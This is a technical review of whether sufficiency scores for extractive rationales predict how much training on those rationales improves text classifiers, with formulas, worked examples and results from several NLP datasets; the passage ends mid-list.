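# Does sufficiency predict whether extractive rationales improve a text classifier?

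## Rationales, classifiers and the question

An extractive rationale is the part of a text that a person or a computer method marks as the reason for the text's label. For a film review labelled "negative", it might be two or three critical phrases. Researchers use rationales to explain what an existing classifier does and to train better ones. A common score for rationales, sufficiency, measures how closely a classifier's prediction from the rationale alone matches its prediction from the full text. This report examines whether a good sufficiency score, which is easy to compute, is also a sign that training on the rationales will make a classifier more accurate.

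### Text classifiers

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a number for each class and turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. It then predicts the class with the highest probability. For example, it might give a film review a probability of 0.93 for "negative" and 0.07 for "positive". If deleting half the review lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.60, the classifier still predicts "negative", but with much less confidence. Sufficiency measures this kind of change in probability.

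Most of the classifiers in the experiments are transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa, neural networks that have already learned general patterns of language from large amounts of text. Researchers fit such a network to a task by adjusting its weights until it gives high probability to the correct labels in a training set, a collection of labeled texts. They then test it on a separate set of texts not used in training, called the test set.

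Accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly. It flatters a classifier when one class dominates. Suppose 90 of 100 reviews are positive and a classifier calls all 100 positive: it scores 90% and has learned nothing of use. F1 guards against this by combining two figures for a single class. Precision is the share of the texts the classifier put in the class that belong there, and recall is the share of the texts belonging there that it found:

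F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.95 for the positive class and 0 for the negative. Macro-F1 is the average over the classes, here 0.47, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Accuracy and macro-F1 can differ widely in practice. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to assign pathology reports to one of 69 primary cancer sites. It reached an accuracy of 0.885 but a macro-F1 of only 0.567, which suggests that it did much worse on the rarer sites.

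### Where rationales come from

Training on rationales goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They asked annotators to highlight words and phrases in film reviews that would give someone a reason to see or avoid the film. One sample rationale for a positive review was "The romance was enchanting". Annotators were told to highlight enough to make a convincing case, but not to search for every possible rationale. Their thoroughness still varied, with four annotators' averages ranging from 5 to 11 highlights per review.

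A rationale can therefore be adequate and still leave out some of the evidence. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of datasets with human explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) give the example of a reviewer who calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste more words on it. An annotator who marks only "extraordinarily horrendous" has justified the label "negative". But the context (all the words outside the rationale) still contains the refusal, and a reader could guess the label from that alone.

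Annotators usually receive the correct label first and then look for text that supports it, as *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) points out. For that study, however, annotators chose the labels themselves. Other rationales come from annotations collected for a different purpose. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), for example, contains ratings of individual phrases from film reviews, and researchers later created rationales by merging the phrases whose sentiment matched that of the whole snippet.

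Computer methods produce rationales by giving every token an importance score and keeping the highest-scoring tokens. Gradient methods calculate how much a small change in a token's numerical representation would change the classifier's output. Attention methods use the weights with which a transformer combines information from different tokens. LIME runs the classifier many times on altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, set the number of tokens to keep in each dataset to the average number that people had marked there.

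Eight datasets recur in the evidence. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) has the most convenient figures for five of them, and *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) has them for two more.

| Dataset | What the classifier must decide | Average text length | Share of text marked | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
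| SST | Whether a snippet of a film review is positive or negative | 19.3 words | 34.6% | Carton and colleagues |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a full film review is positive or negative | 774.3 words | 11.3% | Carton and colleagues |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 321.7 words | 22.9% | Carton and colleagues |
| FEVER | Whether a Wikipedia passage supports or refutes a claim | 320.7 words | 24.0% | Carton and colleagues |
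| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another | 21.3 words | 25.2% | Carton and colleagues |
| HateXplain | Whether a social-media post is hate speech, offensive or normal | One post | 19% | Kamp and colleagues |
| AURC-8 | Whether a sentence contains an argument on a given topic | One sentence | 41% | Kamp and colleagues |
| SEER pathology reports | Which of 69 sites a cancer started in | 578.5 words | 4.1% | Metzner and colleagues |

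The shares are approximate, because researchers split texts into tokens differently and count over different portions of the data. For SST, Kamp and colleagues report 46%, well above the figure in the table. For MultiRC, DeYoung and colleagues report 17.4% for the training texts. A rationale consists of whole sentences in MultiRC and FEVER, but it can be a few words in SST, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI.

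Some labels have no natural rationale. Of the 8,000 sentences in AURC-8, 3,500 contain no argument and so have nothing to mark, according to *Fine-Grained Argument Unit Recognition and Classification* (2019), which introduced the dataset. In the remaining sentences the marks cover 69.9% of the tokens, so few sentences are close to the overall average of about 40%. Neutral pairs in e-SNLI pose a similar difficulty, because their label reflects a missing connection between two sentences, which annotators cannot highlight.

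Annotators also disagree. *HateXplain* (2020), which introduced the dataset of that name, applied Zaidan and colleagues' idea to hate speech, with three annotators per post. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports their agreement as 0.49 for the rationales and 0.42 for the labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Anyone who uses the data must decide whether a word belongs to the rationale when one annotator marked it or only when all of them did. For the SEER reports, which come from cancer registries in three US states, oncology data specialists checked a sample of diagnoses that software had assigned and highlighted supporting text where they disagreed with the software's first choice.

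### Faithfulness, plausibility and the two uses of a rationale

Plausibility is how closely an explanation matches the reason people would give. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that the two must be kept apart, since an explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a classifier might learn a shortcut from a training set in which reviews of one studio's films were mostly negative. It might then label the "extraordinarily horrendous" review negative because the studio's name appears in it. The words "extraordinarily horrendous" would be a plausible rationale for that label, but not a faithful one. The studio's name would be a faithful rationale, although no human reader would accept it as a reason.

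Plausibility is fairly easy to measure by counting the overlap with human rationales. Faithfulness is harder because nobody can observe a network's reasons directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests such as sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues proposed sufficiency as a measure of faithfulness but called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question, and it remains one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, notes that the tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with the task and the model.

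Human rationales don't fit this scheme well. The annotator has never seen the classifier, so there is no particular reason to expect it to rely on the words they marked. Metzner and colleagues assume that specialists' rationales are plausible and treat their faithfulness as something to test. A sufficiency score for a human rationale measures how one classifier responds to the words the annotator chose.

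The distinction matters because the two uses of a rationale can call for highlighting different words. Someone explaining a finished model looks for the words that drove its prediction. If the studio's name drove it, a good explanation highlights the studio's name. Someone teaching a new model uses the rationale to try to change the model, and the studio's name is then one of the worst things to highlight. Researchers developed sufficiency for explaining finished models, so its value for teaching new ones needs separate evidence.

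The argument for training with rationales is that they help with what Zaidan and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. A review of several hundred words has a single label, and any of the words might be responsible for it. A learning algorithm ordinarily needs many examples to work out which words matter, and highlighting them can reduce that number. In *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008), highlights are available only in training, and the classifier must label new documents without them. The measure of success is therefore the training gain, the change in a classifier's test score on ordinary full texts when researchers use rationales in training.

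### From a cheap score to a better classifier

Collecting rationales takes time and money. Zaidan and colleagues timed four annotators. Three took roughly twice as long to label a review and mark rationales as to label it alone, and the fourth took more than four times as long. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) timed crowd workers on 200 SST snippets. On average, workers took 141 seconds to label a snippet, 110 seconds to mark a rationale for a known label, and 263 seconds to do both. At those rates, 48 hours of work yields either 1,229 newly labelled snippets or 657 with labels and rationales. Specialist texts cost more to annotate. DeYoung and colleagues paid medical professionals about $13 per article to mark all the evidence in reports of clinical trials, which took around half an hour each.

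Money spent on rationales could therefore pay for more labelled texts instead, and a research team needs to know in advance which is the better use of it. The direct test is to collect the rationales, train classifiers with and without them, repeat the training a few times to average out chance, and compare the results, but by then the team has already paid for the rationales. Measuring sufficiency requires only one classifier trained on plain labels and two predictions for each text. If sufficiency predicted the training gain, a team could annotate a few hundred texts as a pilot, score the rationales and decide whether to pay for the rest. A team that already had a large collection could keep only the rationales with good scores.

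Kamp and colleagues set out to test a version of the hope that rationales with good sufficiency scores will improve a classifier. A score is good when a classifier that sees only the rationale gives the label almost the same probability as it did with the full text. The argument for this hope has two steps. The *information step* goes from a good score to the claim that the rationale carries the information that settles the label. The *training step* goes from that claim to the conclusion that a model that learns to use the rationale should improve.

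Either step can fail without the other. The information step fails if the probability stays high for some reason other than the meaning of the marked words. For example, a classifier that is biased towards "negative" whatever it reads will make almost any rationale for a negative review look sufficient.

It is also not obvious in advance that training on rationales with better sufficiency scores should bring larger gains. The classifier that produced the score learned from labels alone. If it already predicts the right label from the marked words, it may have learned those cues without help, and the rationale would then teach it little. Kamp and colleagues mention this sort of redundancy as one reason why training on rationales might bring no improvement. A rationale with a poor score could even be more useful, if it points to evidence the classifier has missed.

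The two steps also require different experiments. Feeding rationales to a classifier and recording its predictions provides evidence about the information step. Testing the training step requires training a model with the rationales and evaluating it on full texts.

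## How sufficiency is calculated

### From a design condition to a score

Sufficiency was first used as a condition for building a model, and later as a way to test a finished one. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, wanted a neural network that would show which words its predictions were based on. They trained a generator, which selects words from the text, together with an encoder, which makes a prediction from those words alone. For example, if the system predicts five stars for a beer's appearance, the generator should have selected a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

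The system had no human rationales to learn from. Instead, training minimised a cost with three parts:

cost = prediction error + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × breaks in the selection

The prediction error is the squared difference between the encoder's prediction and the reviewer's actual rating. The other two terms, weighted by the constants λ₁ and λ₂, favour a few unbroken phrases over many scattered words. A good selection therefore had to be short but sufficient for an accurate prediction. The researchers checked the selections against reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. About 96% of the words selected for appearance were in sentences marked as being about appearance.

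*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) defines a rationale as sufficient if the probabilities of the labels given the rationale equal their probabilities given the full text. It also shows why sufficiency is not enough on its own. If the generator can predict the label, it could select the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The encoder could then predict the label from the word's position, so these one-word rationales would be sufficient but explain nothing. In this problem, called label leakage, the rationale reveals the label through its form or position rather than the meaning of its words. In a similar case from practice, one system selected ". looks", "no" and "no" from a review that compared a beer to swamp water.

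The remedy was a condition called comprehensiveness, which requires the context to leave clearly more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does. Selecting the first and last words fails this condition because nearly all the evidence stays in the context. To enforce it, the researchers added a third network that tries to predict the label from the context, and trained the generator to make that network fail. They also limited the length of the rationale, since otherwise the whole text would qualify.

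DeYoung and colleagues turned sufficiency and comprehensiveness into scores for their ERASER benchmark. The encoder of Lei and colleagues had learned from selected words, but the ERASER scores come from a classifier that normally takes full texts as input. This classifier can score any rationale, whether a person or a computer method produced it. It also never had a chance to learn a private code of first and last words. However, it has to judge fragments that may look quite unlike its training texts.

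### The two formulas

Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that classifier m gives to class j on text x, where j is the class with the highest probability on the full text. If r is the rationale and x∖r is the context, then:

sufficiency gap = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

DeYoung and colleagues call the gap itself "sufficiency", which is confusing because a large value means that the rationale is *less* sufficient. For a film review with a marked rationale, the calculation might go as follows:

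1. The classifier receives the full review and gives "positive" a probability of 0.90. Class j is therefore "positive".
2. It receives only the rationale and gives "positive" 0.70. The sufficiency gap is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.
3. It receives only the context and gives "positive" 0.65. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25.

A good rationale has a small gap and high comprehensiveness. The classifier predicts "positive" all three times here, so only its confidence changes. (Counting correct predictions from rationales alone gives a different measure, sufficiency-accuracy.)

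A rationale can be fully sufficient yet barely comprehensive. Carton and colleagues describe a Wikipedia comment that contained two personal attacks, of which the annotator had marked only one. The classifier lost no confidence when it received only the marked attack. It also lost almost none (0.001) when it received only the rest of the comment, because the other attack was still there.

The opposite happened with a pair of sentences from e-SNLI. One described a man who "sits" on a couch, the other a man who is "laying" on it, and the annotator had marked those two verbs. Removing the verbs lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.999, but keeping only the verbs lowered it by 0.998. Most readers would accept the verbs as the reason for the label "contradiction". Carton and colleagues attribute the result to the classifier, which had not learned that the two verbs conflict. A large drop in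 confidence on the rationale alone can therefore come from a weakness in either the classifier or the rationale.

### Scoring a ranking of words

ERASER also has a graded version of the score for LIME and similar methods, which rank all the words instead of simply marking some of them. It tries several lengths of rationale: keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, calculate the gap each time and take the average. Here is how that might look for the same review, with its probability of 0.90 on the full text:

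| Words kept | Probability of "positive" | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Top 5% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Top 10% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Top 20% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Top 50% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.22 |

Graded comprehensiveness instead removes the top 1% of words, then the top 5% and so on, and averages the falls in probability. A method does well on both scores if it gives the highest ranks to the words that most affect the classifier's prediction.

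The averaging method varies. DeYoung and colleagues' published formula includes a sixth step, numbered zero, with an empty rationale. If the classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.50 on an empty text, including that step would raise the average in the table from 0.22 to 0.25.

Short texts cause another discrepancy. In a 20-word text, the top 1% (rounded up) and the top 5% are the same word. The software toolkit ferret skips a selection that repeats the previous one, while a plain average over five steps would count that word twice. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) avoids fixed percentages by removing words one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked, and averaging over every step. The last step removes the whole text, so even an ideal ranking usually scores above zero.

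For human rationales without a ranking, studies use only the single gap, as in the worked example.

### Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

Carton and colleagues turned the scale around so that a higher score is better, and Metzner and colleagues adopted their formula:

bounded sufficiency = 1 − max(0, sufficiency gap)

The "max" replaces any negative gap with zero, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. In the worked example, bounded sufficiency is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Kamp and colleagues kept the original subtraction but renamed the result "contextual impact", reasoning that a higher value means the context contributed more to the prediction. They also used the probability of the true class rather than the predicted class.

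| Source | Name of the score | Good value | Class | Negative gaps | Treatment of the context | Score in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | Sufficiency | Low | Predicted | Kept | Deleted | 0.20 |
| Carton and colleagues | Sufficiency | High | Predicted | Counted as zero | Deleted | 0.80 |
| Metzner and colleagues | Sufficiency | High | Predicted | Counted as zero | Deleted | 0.80 |
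| Kamp and colleagues | Contextual impact | Near zero | True | Kept | Deleted, with masking as a check | 0.20 if the review is positive, −0.20 if it is negative |

A "sufficiency of 0.20" can therefore mean that the classifier's probability fell by 0.20 or by 0.80. Other papers use other variants. For example, *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) normalises the bounded score against the classifier's output on a blank input.

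Sufficiency can be calculated for the predicted class or the true class. These are the same when the classifier is right. But if the review in the example is really negative, the gap for the true class is −0.20, because the classifier gave "negative" 0.10 on the full text and 0.30 on the rationale. With two classes, the sign flips for every text that the classifier gets wrong.

The true-class gap is tied to the classifier's accuracy. A gap above 0.50 is possible only if the classifier gave the true class a probability above 0.50 on the full text, and so predicted it correctly. With two classes, a gap below −0.50 is possible only if the classifier's prediction on the full text was wrong. Both limits follow from the subtraction, whatever words the rationale contains.

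A negative gap means the class became more probable without the context. If the rationale in the example had produced 0.97 for "positive", the gap would have been −0.07. Kamp and colleagues show a case from SST in which the words "the greatest family-oriented" made "positive" more probable than the full snippet did. They interpret the remaining words as noise that had pulled the classifier away from the right label. A reviewer's reservations about a film could have the same effect, although a reader would be unlikely to consider them noise.

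Carton and colleagues count negative gaps as zero, arguing that no rationale should score above 1. They found similar overall patterns without this rule, but it can change an average considerably. For example, if two reviews have gaps of 0.20 and −0.20 and negative gaps count, the average gap is zero. The rationales then look perfectly sufficient, although the classifier's confidence moved substantially on both reviews. Bounded sufficiency gives scores of 0.80 and 1.00, which average 0.90.

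The choice matters because some classifiers produce many negative gaps. Across the tasks Kamp and colleagues studied, the average gap tended to be positive for BERT but negative for ModernBERT, a newer model of the same general kind.

**Deleting or masking.** Deleting the words outside the rationale brings together rationale words that were far apart. Masking instead replaces each word outside the rationale with a placeholder token. The difference is considerable for long texts. In Movie Reviews, an average rationale has about 82 words, so masking would surround them with nearly 700 placeholders. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) defines sufficiency without specifying which replacement to use.

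Metzner and colleagues preferred deletion to masking when preparing their contexts, because masked text might have taught a model where the rationales had been. Kamp and colleagues tried both on 14 versions of their tasks. The average gap had the same sign under deletion and masking in 13 versions for BERT and in 12 for Pythia, a model that processes text from left to right. Of the four conventions, this choice probably affected their results the least.

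### What counts as a good score

Even with the conventions fixed, a gap of 0.20 is hard to judge on its own. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compared each method with a baseline that ranked the words at random, averaged over ten runs. The table shows some of their graded scores, where lower is better.

| Dataset | LIME | Attention | Gradient | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.093 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.330 |
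| FEVER | 0.014 | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | −0.079 | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.081 |
| e-SNLI | 0.389 | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.487 |

On Movie Reviews, all three methods did far better than chance. On FEVER, the attention method scored 0.122, the same as random words, and on e-SNLI it did worse than chance. LIME had the best score on all four datasets, perhaps partly because it finds important words by altering the text, which is similar to how the metric works.

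Comparing scores between datasets is even riskier. Random words on MultiRC (0.081) scored better than LIME on Movie Reviews (0.093), but this doesn't mean they made better rationales. On BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, random words scored 0.005, which is almost perfect. The classifier there was poor, with an F1 of 0.471, and its probabilities may have changed little whatever text it received. A low score is weak evidence for a rationale if random words score as low.

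DeYoung and colleagues, who introduced the score, wrote, "We do not claim that these are necessarily the best metrics", and described their leaderboard as a "results board" that favoured no single measure. They designed the scores for rationales produced by models. Carton and colleagues extended their use to human rationales the following year.

### What the formula leaves out

The gap does not penalize long rationales. If the rationale is the whole text, the two probabilities are identical and the gap is zero. Fixing the number of words solves this for rationales selected by a computer, but human rationales vary in length. Among the 96,679 pathology rationales that Metzner and colleagues used for training, about 16,200 had only one or two words and about 15,600 had 26 or more. The longer ones are more likely to include the words the classifier relies on.

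The predicted-class version also does not depend on whether the prediction is correct. If a classifier wrongly labels a review positive with a probability of 0.90, and does the same when given only the marked words, the rationale gets a perfect score for reproducing a mistake. That is acceptable when the score is used to evaluate explanations of the classifier, but not when it is used to choose training material.

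The sufficiency formula uses a single classifier, whose weights don't change. DeYoung and colleagues contrast their graded scores, which reuse an existing model, with ROAR, a 2019 method that trains a new model each time it removes another share of the input.

Metzner and colleagues may have calculated sufficiency differently. They report using experiments in which they trained separate models on full reports, rationales and contexts. If the two probabilities in the subtraction came from different models, the score partly reflects differences between those models. It still would not measure the training gain.

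## Whether training on rationales improves classifiers

Training on rationales often improves a classifier, but with pre-trained networks the gain is usually a percentage point or less on text similar to the training data. Gains on less similar text can be larger, though they vary more between training runs. Sufficiency would have to predict differences of this size to be useful.

### Four ways to train on rationales

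Training works by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the predictions are poor. For a single text, the usual loss is:

label loss = −log(probability of the correct class)

The loss is 0 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls. The four main methods of training on rationales change either the texts used to calculate the loss or the loss function itself.

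The simplest method is to use rationales as extra training samples. Researchers copy the marked words out of a text, give this fragment the text's label and add it to the training set. The loss function stays the same. Metzner and colleagues did this with the specialists' rationales for pathology reports.

Another method is to teach word-level labels alongside the main task. The network gets an additional output, which predicts for every word whether the annotator marked it:

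total loss = label loss + λ × average word loss

The word loss works like the label loss, with "marked" and "unmarked" as the two classes. The constant λ sets its weight, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Both outputs share most of the network, so learning to find the evidence may also improve label prediction. But training doesn't require the classifier to use what the word-level output has learned. Kamp and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why word-level labels did worse than attention regularisation in an earlier comparison.

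Attention regularisation acts on a transformer's attention weights. BERT places a special token at the start of each text and predicts the class from that token's final representation. The special token's attention weights add up to 1. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, set a target for each weight by dividing 1 equally among the rationale tokens and giving the context 0. The loss then has two parts:

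total loss = label loss + λ × attention loss

attention loss = Σᵢ (aᵢ − dᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the attention to token i and dᵢ is its target. Suppose an annotator has marked two words of a five-word text, so the targets are 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. If every word receives 0.2, the attention loss is 2 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.30. If the marked words receive 0.35 each and the others 0.10, it falls to 0.075. The total loss therefore falls even if the prediction stays the same.

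A transformer layer computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, called heads. Researchers differ in whether they regularise all the heads or only some, and in how they measure the distance from the target.

An extract-then-predict model works like the system of Lei and colleagues, with an extractor that selects words for a predictor. When human rationales are available, researchers replace the penalty on long selections with a penalty for disagreeing with the annotator:

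total loss = label loss + λ × average word loss

The formula is the same as for word-level labels, but here the predictor never sees the words the extractor leaves out, so a mistake by the extractor can hide the evidence. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) found that the plain version did worse than ordinary BERT on two of three datasets, while the best of many variants gained about 0.4 to 3 points.

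### A large gain with a simple classifier

Zaidan and colleagues obtained one of the clearest gains in 2007 with a support vector machine, a classifier that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. They used a variant of extra training samples. For each rationale, they made a contrast document by deleting that rationale and leaving the rest of the review in place. For a positive review, training then favoured weights that satisfied this condition:

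score of the original − score of the contrast document ≥ μ

The margin μ is a positive constant, and the signs are reversed for negative reviews. If deleting "the romance was enchanting" hardly changes a review's score, those words have too little weight in the classifier, and training increases that weight.

With 1,600 training reviews, the rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. The test set had only 200 reviews, so the gain was about seven more correct classifications. However, the researchers averaged the results over nine overlapping training sets, and the difference was statistically significant.

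Rationales also look like a reasonable use of annotators' time. Training on 800 reviews with rationales gave 89.3% accuracy, slightly above the 88.5% from 1,600 reviews with labels alone. Since marking rationales roughly doubled the time for most annotators, the two training sets would take about the same time to annotate. Marking rationales in only half of the 800 reviews still gave 89.2%.

The gain depended on keeping the full reviews in the training data. A classifier that Zaidan and colleagues trained on the marked phrases alone was less accurate on full reviews than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed. Treating each phrase as a separate sample improved accuracy somewhat, but it remained lower than with ordinary training. Although the annotator had marked strong evidence, the classifier also learned from the context.

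This classifier was trained only on the reviews. BERT has already been pretrained on other text, so highlights may add less.

### Smaller gains with pre-trained networks

Stacey and colleagues ran one of the most careful tests with BERT. They trained it on the roughly 550,000 sentence pairs of e-SNLI, regularising three of the 12 attention heads in its last layer, and averaged accuracy over 25 runs with different random seeds.

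| Test set | Contents | Without rationales | With rationales | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test | Pairs like those in training | 89.77% | 90.17% | +0.40 |
| SNLI-hard | SNLI test pairs that a model got wrong when it saw only the second sentence | 79.36% | 80.15% | +0.79 |
| MNLI matched | Pairs from another dataset | 72.28% | 73.19% | +0.91 |
| MNLI mismatched | Pairs from another dataset | 72.52% | 73.36% | +0.84 |
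| HANS | Pairs on which common shortcuts based on sentence structure fail | 56.83% | 58.42% | +1.59 |
| ANLI | Pairs designed to be difficult for models | 31.81% | 31.41% | −0.40 |

The gain on the SNLI test set is real but small. The classifier gave about 39 more correct answers out of 9,824, which is about 4% fewer errors. With DeBERTa, a stronger network, accuracy rose only from 92.59% to 92.69%, or just over 1% fewer errors.

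The main results used both highlighted words and words from annotators' written explanations. In a smaller comparison with five runs, the gain was 0.52 points with highlights alone and 0.57 with both, so the highlights could have produced most of the benefit.

Stacey and colleagues tested whether an attention loss helps simply by regularizing the network, regardless of which words it targets. They shuffled the attention targets within each sentence, and SNLI accuracy fell to 89.50%, below that of ordinary training. The annotators' choice of words therefore mattered, and directing attention to the wrong words did some harm.

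The evidence from hate speech is less certain. *HateXplain* reports that attention regularisation raised BERT's accuracy from 0.690 to 0.698 and its macro-F1 from 0.674 to 0.687. A recurrent network, an older design that reads words in sequence, improved by similar amounts. With regularisation, BERT classified about 15 more posts correctly in a test set of around 1,900, and the published results do not include how much scores varied between runs.

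In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) regularised a single head of BERT on the same dataset and repeated the training with five seeds, which gives an estimate of that variation. Accuracy was 0.696 (standard deviation 0.007) and macro-F1 was 0.682 (standard deviation 0.010). The improvements in *HateXplain* are therefore only slightly larger than the typical variation between runs. Eilertsen and colleagues took their baseline figures from *HateXplain* but split the posts into training and test sets themselves, so their small advantage over ordinary BERT (accuracy 0.690) is weak evidence of a gain.

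The highest accuracy in their comparison, 0.704, came from a 2022 model by Kim, Lee and Sohn, who first trained BERT to predict hidden parts of the rationales and then to classify posts. Its macro-F1 of 0.699 is 0.025 higher than ordinary BERT's, so word-level labels may work better here when they are used before training on the main task.

*HateXplain* also found that training on rationales made BERT better at separating toxic from normal posts that mention a targeted community. Its score rose from 0.762 to 0.807, where 1 is perfect. Eilertsen and colleagues' version scored only 0.714, so this benefit may depend on the details of the method.

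A classifier can become more accurate while one version of its sufficiency score gets worse. *HateXplain* calculated sufficiency from the five words that each model treated as most important. When the words were ranked by attention, the sufficiency gap grew from 0.057 to 0.160 after training on rationales, although accuracy rose. When they were ranked by LIME, the gap fell slightly, from 0.008 to 0.004. These scores describe the trained models' own explanations, so they do not test whether the sufficiency of human rationales predicts a gain.

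### Larger but less reliable gains on other domains

Rationales could be especially useful when new texts differ from the training texts. A shortcut that works on one collection of reviews may fail on another, but the words a person would give as the reason for a label should remain relevant. Stacey and colleagues' results fit this idea on MNLI, where the gains were about twice the gain on the SNLI test set, but not on ANLI. Kamp and colleagues found a sharper contrast for BERT, whose F1 rose by 14% on arguments about unseen topics but by only 1% on familiar ones.

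Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested the idea on reviews by training a RoBERTa-based classifier on SST-2, the two-class version of SST, and testing it on SST and four other collections. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of macro-F1 over 15 runs, as percentages.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Attention regularisation | Difference |
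|---|---|---|---|
| SST test | 94.36 ± 0.48 | 94.33 ± 0.72 | −0.03 |
| Movie Reviews | 91.01 ± 4.38 | 93.10 ± 2.44 | +2.09 |
| Yelp | 94.41 ± 0.99 | 95.09 ± 0.44 | +0.68 |
| IMDB | 91.20 ± 1.63 | 91.87 ± 1.10 | +0.67 |
| Amazon film and TV reviews | 83.89 ± 0.89 | 84.10 ± 0.56 | +0.21 |

The average score did not rise on SST itself, but it rose on all four other collections. The largest gain, on Movie Reviews, is also the least certain, because results from ordinary training varied widely between runs there. Judging by the standard deviations, only the Yelp gain is more than twice its standard error. Ferreira and colleagues note that a few poor runs exaggerate the average improvement. Attention regularisation seems to have helped partly by making such runs less common.

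### Whether the classifier uses the rationales

A gain after attention regularisation doesn't prove that the classifier has started to rely on the marked words. By the last layer of a transformer, each token's representation contains information from other tokens, so the classifier can attend to a marked word in that layer and still use information from the rest of the text.

Ferreira and colleagues checked for this using measures of word importance that were not used in training. They calculated how often each measure ranked marked words above unmarked ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For attention in the last layer, which the loss targeted directly, the score rose from 35.6 to 78.6. For DecompX, which follows each token's contribution through all the layers, it barely moved, from 58.5 to 58.4. For ALTI, another of the measures not used in training, it rose modestly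 from 59.0 to 64.5. Training apparently had little effect on which words the predictions depended on, despite the large change in attention.

To force a real change, they then minimised the label loss on the condition that the explanation loss stayed close to the lowest value it could reach, instead of adding the two losses together. They also replaced last-layer attention with attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers and is harder to satisfy with a superficial change. The DecompX score rose to 76.9, so the classifier seemed to rely much more on the marked words. But its macro-F1 on SST fell from 94.36 to 91.11, and it also did worse than ordinary training on the other four collections.

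This result is evidence against the training step, the idea that a model should improve if it learns to use rationales. It comes from one network and one task, and the condition was severe, so a milder one might still have helped. But it is consistent with the hate-speech results. Eilertsen and colleagues' classifier had almost the same accuracy as the supervised BERT in *HateXplain*, even though its attention overlapped far more with human rationales (0.539 against 0.120).

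Stacey and colleagues' results suggest that, in other tasks, the effect can extend beyond the attention weights that are trained directly. Models trained on SNLI often guess the answer from the second sentence alone. Regularising all 12 heads in the last layer also raised the first sentence's share of attention in the layer below from 31.1% to 54.2%, although no loss acted on that layer directly. The larger gain on SNLI-hard, where guessing from the second sentence fails, also suggests this. However, the evidence from the layer below still comes from attention weights, and unlike Ferreira and colleagues, Stacey and colleagues did not use separate measures of importance.

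### When an explanation has something to add

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, studied why explanations help in some cases and not in others. In their framework, an explanation can be a target for the model to predict, an input, or a prior that makes some settings of the model's weights more likely than others. Word-level labels are targets, and attention regularisation works as a prior. Hase and Bansal mainly tested written explanations as inputs, using a model that retrieved explanations of training examples for each new text and processed them together with the text.

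The first experiment used an artificial task in which explanations were clearly useful. Each example was a sequence of numbers, and the label depended on which of two particular numbers appeared more often. This pair varied between 500 hidden versions of the task, and the explanations identified it. With 5,000 training examples, retrieving explanations raised accuracy by about 37 points, to more than 98%. Training on ten times as many examples without explanations gave only 87%.

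On three real datasets, the same approach produced differences between −0.35 and +0.63 points, none of them statistically significant. One dataset, e-SNLI, has an explanation for every training pair. The other two had only about 200 explanations each, so they were a weaker test. On one of those two, doubling the labelled examples from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by a statistically significant 1.28 points.

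Hase and Bansal proposed six conditions for success. The most general is that the model must be able to infer something relevant from the text and explanation together that it cannot infer as well from the text alone. The other five concern retrieval:

- An easily computed feature must link explanations to new texts.
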